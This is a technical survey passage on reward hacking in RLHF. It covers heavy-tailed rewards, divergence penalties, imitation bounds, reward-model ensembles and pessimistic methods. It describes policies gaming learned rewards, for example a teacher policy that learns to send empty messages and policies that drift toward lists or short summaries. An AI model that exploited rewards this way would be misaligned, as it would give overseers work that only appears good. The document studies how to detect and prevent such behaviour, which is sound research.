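Suppose that the reference produces a reward above t with probability t^(−2), for t of at least 1. Its mean reward is 2, and the average of all rewards above t is 2t. Two versions of the construction give:

| Rewards above | Reference probability | New probability | Added to the mean | KL, in nats | Chi-squared |
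|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 20 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 million | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00001 | 200 | 0.0002 | 10,000 |

If the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, then 0.01 nats could add no more than 0.14 to the mean.

The new policy in the first row behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. If the true utility is light-tailed, the average true utility hardly changes, and the enormous proxy reward is nearly all error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The word "catastrophic" overstates the theorem, which describes a policy that gains nothing over the reference but need not do harm.

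For a heavy-tailed reward, the penalised objective therefore has no upper limit, however strong the penalty is. A bounded reward prevents this, but clipping a reward can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would no longer distinguish between very large gains of different sizes, or between very large losses. A language model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its reward always has a maximum. The theorem still matters in practice if that maximum is very large and the rewards below it look heavy-tailed.

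The last column of the table suggests a remedy, since the chi-squared divergence grows as the exploit becomes more extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward, provided that the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. In the Rényi family, order 1 is KL and order 2 is the logarithm of one plus chi-squared. The tail condition covers many heavy tails, but not the power law in the table. The bound also stays above zero as the divergence budget shrinks to zero, so it rules out unlimited gains but does not show that small budgets allow only small gains.

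In the experiments, rewards were made heavy-tailed artificially by raising them to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves their ranking. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi penalty of order 2 to 10, the score was much more stable. All the runs used the same penalty strength, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may simply come from a larger penalty.

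### Light tails help only if the errors are independent

With light-tailed rewards, a small KL divergence from the reference permits only a small change in mean reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit, because the policy keeps selecting for utility even though it also selects for error.

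Independence between utility and error is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it don't guarantee that harder selection keeps raising utility. In one counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a utility between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of utility and has a light tail. But nearly all of the very high proxy scores come from responses in that middle range with large positive errors, so harder selection can't push the average utility above 1.

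To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavy tail, but its scores on the Llama responses showed no sign of one.

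Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. In the power-law example, a divergence of 0.01 nats was enough to raise it by 20.

These tests measured rewards rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The results also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on utility, so whatever earns a response an undeserved score also tends to make it worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

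A reward model whose scores look light-tailed on ordinary responses may have a heavy tail on responses from a policy optimized against it. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, a heavy upper tail appeared under the KL penalty, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the tail was lighter and the separate model's score levelled off. Tests on the reference policy's responses would have missed the heavy tail.

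### What an imitator cannot rule out

So far the reference has been a policy whose behaviour people accept, but a language model's reference is a learned imitation of human writing. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to an imitation is a much weaker constraint than staying close to the people it imitates.

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that two short distances can't add up to a long one. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, while the imitator takes it with probability 0.001. The divergence of the person from the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never does. Training an imitator to predict the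 person's actions makes the person's divergence from the imitator small, but it doesn't limit the new policy's divergence from the person.

The second point concerns how much probability a careful imitator has to leave on such actions. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so the imitator favours simple explanations, and it updates the weights on what the demonstrator does. (This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal that no computer can carry out.) The argument then runs as follows:

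1. Take any program that fits the data. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event E, which has never happened before, and from then on pursues high reward by any means.
2. The second program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. Its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Both programs predict the same behaviour until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights.
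4. When E does happen, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that adopts this behaviour outright has a divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator, over its whole remaining life.

If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives the behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and 13.9 nats are enough to make it certain. The bound does not depend on how long the policy runs or how cautious the demonstrator was.

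More training data helps very little. Simple events stop being new once they occur in the data, so the simplest event yet to occur gradually becomes more complex, and Δ grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

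For the conclusion to be alarming, near-maximal reward must also be dangerous, and the policy must be capable enough to achieve it. Cohen and colleagues take both assumptions from earlier work on flawed rewards. They don't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which would be worse. Under a total-variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference imitates the trusted person perfectly.

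### A teacher that learned to stay silent

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play the teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

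A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. A weak penalty failed to restrain the policy once it had found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything. A limit built into the network replaced the penalty, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from its reference, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the classifier rated each one neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which increased the reward by leaving room for more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy could not make the conversation completely silent, but it used most of the budget toward that end.

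Nearly all of the policy's divergence from Mixtral came at the beginning. An empty message is unlikely in an ordinary lesson, but after several of them Mixtral predicts more, so continuing adds almost no divergence. This is the practical counterpart of the switch in the theorem, where the policy diverges once and then follows a pattern that the imitator is likely to continue.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%. It preferred the 10-nat policy's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 82%. Each budget had only three runs, excluding a fourth 10-nat run that the researchers discarded because it had learned too little.

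A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy make a pattern certain only if the reference produces it with a probability of at least e^(−10), or about one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues did not measure the training data, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training has a teacher who keeps answering remarks with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human teachers than from Mixtral.

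Divergence per token was a poor guide to how much the behaviour changed. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the limit on total divergence fixed, divergence per token fell, yet empty messages were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Switching to empty messages adds the same total divergence however long the policy then stays silent. A fixed limit per token would therefore permit a switch in a long conversation that it would rule out in a short one. They advise developers to monitor total divergence.

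They note that Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and they consider both the model and the training too weak to show the full failure. In the theorem, the dangerous behaviour is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment does not test that step. It does support the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that its demonstrators would not have followed, while staying close to the imitator.

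### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator itself pessimistic. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models, so an action gets some probability if even one plausible model gives it some. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns a 90% probability to a teacher answering and 10% to the teacher staying silent, while another assigns 100% to answering. The pessimistic imitator gives 0.9 to answering and zero to silence. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks the demonstrator for help.

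The plausible set depends on a number α between 0 and 1. The imitator ranks its models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. Let μ be the true model of the demonstrator and w(μ) its starting weight. If μ is among the candidates and α is below δ × w(μ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains μ at every moment, for ever. The lowest probability in the set can't exceed the one that μ gives, so for every policy π,

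KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

Limiting the first divergence therefore also limits the second. If the demonstrator would never take an action, no policy within a finite limit takes it either. The argument is the same as in the bandit case, except that the lower bound is on each action's probability instead of its value.

How often the imitator declines to act depends largely on α. If describing the demonstrator takes 100 bits, w(μ) is about 10^(−30), and α has to be smaller still. The set then holds many models, and some of them are bound to disagree in an unfamiliar situation. The only policy within the budget may be one that often declines to act. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the imitator's requests for help become rare, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this and still lead to about 2,000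 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. They also accept that the method would keep a very capable system well below its best performance.

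### Penalising the states that a policy reaches

Even when the reference is trustworthy, a penalty that compares only actions can stay small while the new policy reaches very different states. Suppose that at every step the reference has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that leads to a permanent bad state, and the new policy has a 1.1% chance. The penalty for this difference is 0.016 nats per step. After 200 steps, the reference has reached the bad state in 18% of cases and the new policy in 89%.

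Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed this kind of drift in a simulator of diabetes patients. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference looked similar to it at each decision, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

They define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference. They prove that, for any policy that visits only pairs the reference also visits,

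true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Both gains are measured relative to the reference, in standard deviations of each reward under the reference. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies. The proof uses the same inequality that Huang and colleagues use to argue for a chi-squared penalty. It applies the inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, which has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference.

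With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.19 standard deviations if χ² is 2. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so improvement isn't guaranteed. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a learner that maximises it can't do worse than the reference, as long as it knows r and estimates χ² accurately. It may not do better, though. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the bound positive. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a lower bound of this kind.

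They compared penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs in the four with many steps, where higher is better and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited pairs | Chi-squared on visited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
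| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose simulator, almost all of the improvement came from comparing the state-action pairs the policies visit instead of their actions, as the drift there would suggest. In the grid, where the proxy rewards a robot for standing in a spot from which all the tomatoes look watered, most of the improvement came from replacing KL with chi-squared.

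Each figure is for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. A developer who has only the proxy can't do that, although the chi-squared penalty on visited pairs also worked over a wider range of strengths. The method also needs a second network to estimate visit frequencies, because they have no simple formula. This network learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and the guarantee doesn't account for errors in its estimates.

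In the fifth setting, a language model writes a single response to a prompt that does not depend on the policy, so penalising visited state-action pairs is the same as penalising actions. The chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties on pairs and on actions to differ once models hold long conversations or use tools, because a model's earlier actions then affect what it sees next.

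## Does marking down uncertain rewards prevent reward hacking?

A divergence penalty discourages a policy from leaving its reference even where the learned reward is accurate. The alternative is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain, then optimise the lowered reward. This is closer to the lower confidence bounds in the bandit example, where each arm's deduction depended on how many records it had. But a response that nobody has written before has no records to count, so developers need another way to measure the reward model's uncertainty.

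A common measure of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, which learn from the same human comparisons but differ in random settings such as the order of the data. If the models give a response very different scores, most of them must be wrong about it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

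### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single formula. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution q, but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The worst case is then

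min over q of { E_q[r] + β KL(q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This is the formula for uncertain transitions, with the reward in place of the next state's value. The adversary again multiplies each probability by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts probability towards low rewards, and shifts more of it when β is small.

Suppose three reward models score a response at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.127.

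| β | Adversary's weight on the lowest score | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 51% | 0.533 | 0.537 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.464 | 0.473 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 0.310 | 0.283 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.155 | −0.667 |

For large β, the formula approaches the mean. For small β, the lowest score dominates the average, and the result is close to 0.1 + β log 3, which approaches the minimum. In between, a good approximation is the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if p is normal.

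The choice of β can change which response ranks higher. If a second response has scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, its value is about 0.50 at both β = 1 and β = 0.5. The disputed response has a higher value than the second at β = 1 and a lower value at β = 0.5.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the KL penalty, so that λ needs no separate tuning, though they note that the two need not be equal. They also recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the rest of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. These two suggestions do not combine well at the usual penalty strengths. At β = 0.05, the variance rule gives the disputed response a value of −0.667, far below any score a model gave it. In their reinforcement learning runs, Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 in one comparison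 and a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the formula would give a λ of 50. Hahami and colleagues think a freely chosen λ may compensate for ensemble variances that do not match the true uncertainty.

The formula does not itself justify pessimism. If the learner instead treats the KL-penalised objective as Bayesian inference, as Korbak and colleagues do, and averages over the uncertain reward, both minus signs become plus signs, so uncertainty raises the reward. At β = 0.2, the disputed response would be worth 0.777 instead of 0.310. The argument for the lower figure is that optimisation selects for overrated responses, the same selection bias that misleads a greedy learner in a bandit.

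### What the first ensemble experiments found

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained five small reward models on the larger model's labels, using the same data but different random seeds, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against the ensemble of these five models.

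In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, true reward did not decline under the lowest-score rule or the variance rule, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and its final policy was considerably worse.

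Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's variance from its mean score helped by discouraging the policy from moving towards responses that some of the reward models overrated, as the policy trained on the mean alone had done. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximised the mean alone, but only about 20% when the variance was penalised.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after using real human comparisons. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

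Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members had different pretraining. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single model chose them, 87.3% when five models with the same pretraining did, and 90% when five with different pretraining did. A still larger reward model judged these comparisons. It was trained on the same human data, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a language model not trained on those data showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score in the ensemble generally worked worse than the alternatives, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

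Even the ensembles whose members were pretrained differently failed when all the members rewarded the same bad habit. In a helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. In summarisation, the output doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leave less to get wrong.

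The list example shows that agreement between models can mislead even when the labels are unbiased. The comparisons did not favour lists, so the models must have extrapolated in the same direction from other features. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the data, but underestimate it far from the data. Optimisation can move a policy into regions where all the models make the same mistake.

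### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

If three reward models all give a response a score of 0.9, its true quality might be 0.9, or it might be 0.4 with a shared error of 0.5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can tell which is true. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general, by showing that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

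Disagreement can even fall as the danger rises. Let J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error of their mean has variance

σ² [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ],

while the expected variance of the scores around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, provided that no model is consistently more generous than another. With five models and σ² = 1, independent errors give the mean an error variance of 0.20 and the scores a spread of 0.80. At a correlation of 0.9, the error variance is 0.92 and the spread is only 0.08. A penalty proportional to the spread would then be a tenth as large, although the mean is much less reliable.

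The formula also gives an effective number of independent models, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.2, this number never exceeds five, however many models the ensemble contains.

Current language models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two responses and compared their errors. Ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

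GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93% on the same benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help, because errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Adding weaker open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of this mixed group was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone, so greater independence does not always make up for lower accuracy.

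The rule for combining reward models' scores may matter less than the choice of models. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for selecting among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. With five reward models, taking the lowest score, penalizing uncertainty, or weighting the scores by the covariance of their errors did not give clearly better answers than taking the plain mean. The test could have missed a modest benefit, because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

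Other ways of measuring uncertainty have given mixed results. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) finds that existing uncertainty estimates, from ensembles and several other methods, usually help identify reliable scores, but not consistently across three preference datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) finds that the best method varies from case to case.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

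Instead of combining several models, a developer can fine-tune one reward model to give low scores wherever the human comparisons permit it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and repeat two steps:

1. Sample 64 responses to each prompt and pick the one with the highest score under the current reward model.
2. Adjust the reward model to reduce the average gap between the picked responses and those of a reference policy, while still predicting the recorded human preferences.

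The second requirement stops the model from lowering every high score. If people clearly preferred a certain kind of response, a model that scored it low would predict their choices badly. The requirement doesn't prevent low scores for responses unlike any in the data. The method is a version of relative pessimism, applied to a reward model instead of a value function.

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward does nearly as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward, as long as the data cover the responses that reward selects. The shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that the class of reward models contains the true reward and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

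They go further in their experiments and claim that a pessimistic reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary. They trained policies with one billion parameters to summarise posts, using reinforcement learning with and without the penalty. A larger language model then compared the summaries with human ones:

| Reward | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence, in nats | Win rate without penalty | Divergence, in nats |
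|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward produced a very poor policy, while the pessimistic reward produced a good one more than 100 nats from the reference. This is strong evidence that a policy can move far from the reference without reward hacking. It is weak evidence for abandoning the penalty, since the ordinary reward with a penalty came within 0.6 points of the best result. The unpenalised pessimistic policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of its direct comparisons with each of six alternatives.

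The theorem does not explain this result either, because it covers only policies that pick the best of n samples. With n = 64, such a policy diverges from the one it samples by at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats. The policy trained with reinforcement learning diverged much further, into regions that responses sampled during fine-tuning were unlikely to reach. It still did well, which is encouraging, but the experiments used small models.

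In the second task, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward reached 98.3% positive sentiment without a penalty, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward with a penalty and 95.0% for DPO, the best of the other methods. The same language model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the task tests whether the method works with limited data, but not whether it works when raters are biased.

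### Pessimism in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling needs no further training of the policy, but drawing more responses also gives the reward model more chances to overrate one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how harmful this can be. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from the reference policy, and let C be the coverage of a good policy we want to match, defined as for χPO. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with that policy is at most of order

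(C/N) log(1/ε) + ε√N.

The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which can multiply the average error by √N. They prove that, for any N, best-of-N does lose about ε√N on some problems, even though a well-covered good policy exists. If ε is 0.01, the loss is roughly 0.1 for 100 samples and 0.5 for 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

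Even with the best N, best-of-N has a loss of order ε^(2/3) on some problems, while the best possible method reduces this to order ε√C. If ε is 0.001 and C is small, these losses are about 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N falls short because N controls both how widely it searches and how much it relies on the reward model.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting β for trust. It samples responses from the reference and accepts each with a probability proportional to

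max{ 0, (r̂ − λ)/β },

where r̂ is the learned reward and λ is a threshold chosen so that this expression averages one over the sample. Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.4, the expression equals 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the method returns the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. In effect, it applies a chi-squared penalty without any training. With the right β, it achieves the best possible order of loss. For any fixed β, its guarantee does not get worse as N grows, but choosing the best β requires knowing ε and C.

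In tests with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples, the pessimistic method's benefit was clearest when the reward model was weak. On school mathematics, best-of-N with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method changed it by +0.9%, within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance, even though Huang and colleagues used the best β for their method and did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers favour best-of-N, and that finer measures of quality would show a larger difference.

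### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A chi-squared penalty treats two responses alike if they are equally rare and have the same score, even if the reward model is reliable on only one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore estimate uncertainty separately for each response. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response. The network should predict well on responses like those and badly on unusual ones. They subtract a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the reward and pick the response with the highest adjusted reward.

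They trained this network only on responses to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for samples of up to 512 responses:

| Test set | Score used to choose | Best at any sample size | At 512 samples |
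|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K | Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Penalty only | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| MATH-500 | Reward and penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty only | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward and penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |

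On GSM8K, combining the reward with the penalty worked best, and accuracy fell only 1.5 points between the best sample size and 512. The penalty also helped on the other two datasets, but it worked best there without the reward. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that adding it to the penalty halved accuracy at 512 samples, a problem that tuning the combination on GSM8K would not have revealed.

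In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 answers to a problem, even though it did not give its result in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. These examples suggest that the penalty favours answers that resemble the policy's usual ones, whether or not their arithmetic is correct. This works when the usual answers are often right and the answers the reward model ranks highest are unusual.

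The signal also depends on the predictor being imperfect. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of small ones, yet led to slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues think that a better predictor also reconstructs unfamiliar responses well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

None of these methods can detect a familiar response that the reward model wrongly favours. Suppose raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, and the policy already gives many confident answers. Every member of an ensemble learns the same preference. Pessimistic fine-tuning has to keep that preference because the human comparisons support it. A network trained on the policy's own responses predicts such answers well. More comparisons from the same raters would bring the ensemble's scores closer together, which would shrink the deduction without correcting the bias.

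A developer needs evidence from outside the reward models to measure an error they share. In mathematics, an answer checker can supply it. Where no exact check exists, Afrin and Shihab show that two imperfect measures of quality are enough if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the reward models. But estimating the shared error precisely takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance of the ensemble's error was 0.017. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs. On open-ended prompts, the two learned measures they tried had a correlation of −0.21, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality.

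## When is pessimism too restrictive?

Pessimism can reject a good policy even when the reward function is correct and every confidence bound is valid. The learner may guard against a combination of errors that the data already rule out, or it may plan as if it could never correct a mistake.

### Worst cases that cannot all happen

Suppose 300 patients each went through the same 100 hourly steps of a treatment, and none had a serious complication. A complication rate of up to about 1% is still plausible for any single step, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 300 patients had a complication at that step. A planner that assumes the worst case for each step separately therefore allows for a 1% rate at every step, which gives a 63% chance of a complication over the whole treatment.

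If the complication rate really were 1% at every step, the chance of all 300 patients completing treatment without a complication would be less than one in 10¹³⁰. Taken together, the records show with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of patients would have a complication at any point during treatment. Each step's limit is reasonable on its own. The excess caution comes entirely from letting every step reach its limit at once, which rectangular ambiguity sets permit.

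Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that planning with such sets means assuming every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once, which rarely happens in practice. Their method limits how many times the environment may depart from the nominal model. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of departing, their theorem implies that, with 95% probability, at most four do. If each departure raises the complication rate at that step from zero to 1%, a planner who allows for four departures has to plan for a 3.9% chance of a complication, compared with 63% if all 100 steps could depart.

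The cap assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If a resistant pathogen raises the rate at every step, all 100 steps depart from the model together and the 63% figure is realistic. A designer who chooses the cap has to know whether the likely errors have a common cause.

Linking the errors also makes planning harder. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the adversary must fix the departures in advance, even with very simple uncertainty sets for each state. The problem becomes tractable if the adversary chooses departures as it goes along and the decision maker sees each one afterwards. The planner works backwards as usual, but keeps track of how many departures remain. This suits a helicopter pilot planning around storms, which are easy to notice, but would be harder for a hospital, because one death rarely shows whether the underlying rate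 has changed.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that some fixed policy is always optimal with rectangular sets, where every state-action pair has its own worst case. When the uncertainties are linked, the best policy may need to remember what has happened so far. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) therefore lets the policy use its whole history. The adversary commits to one set of transition probabilities for the entire run, so what the policy observes at one step is evidence about the other steps.

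### Policies that learn while in use

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In World 1, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. In World 2, these rewards are swapped. Action C gives 0.6 in both. The learner makes ten decisions and sees each reward immediately. The last column of the table gives the guarantee for a variant in which choosing the wrong one of A and B also removes all later rewards.

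| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | Guarantee | Guarantee with irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B by coin toss at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Always C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Try A once, then adapt | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Among fixed policies, "always C" has the best guarantee, which is 6. A policy that tries A once and then adapts is guaranteed 9, because the trial loses at most one payment and reveals which world it is. The adaptive policy is therefore better even by the worst-case criterion. A planner settles for 6 only if it considers only fixed policies or uses a rectangular set, in which A and B could both pay 0 and the trial might reveal nothing useful.

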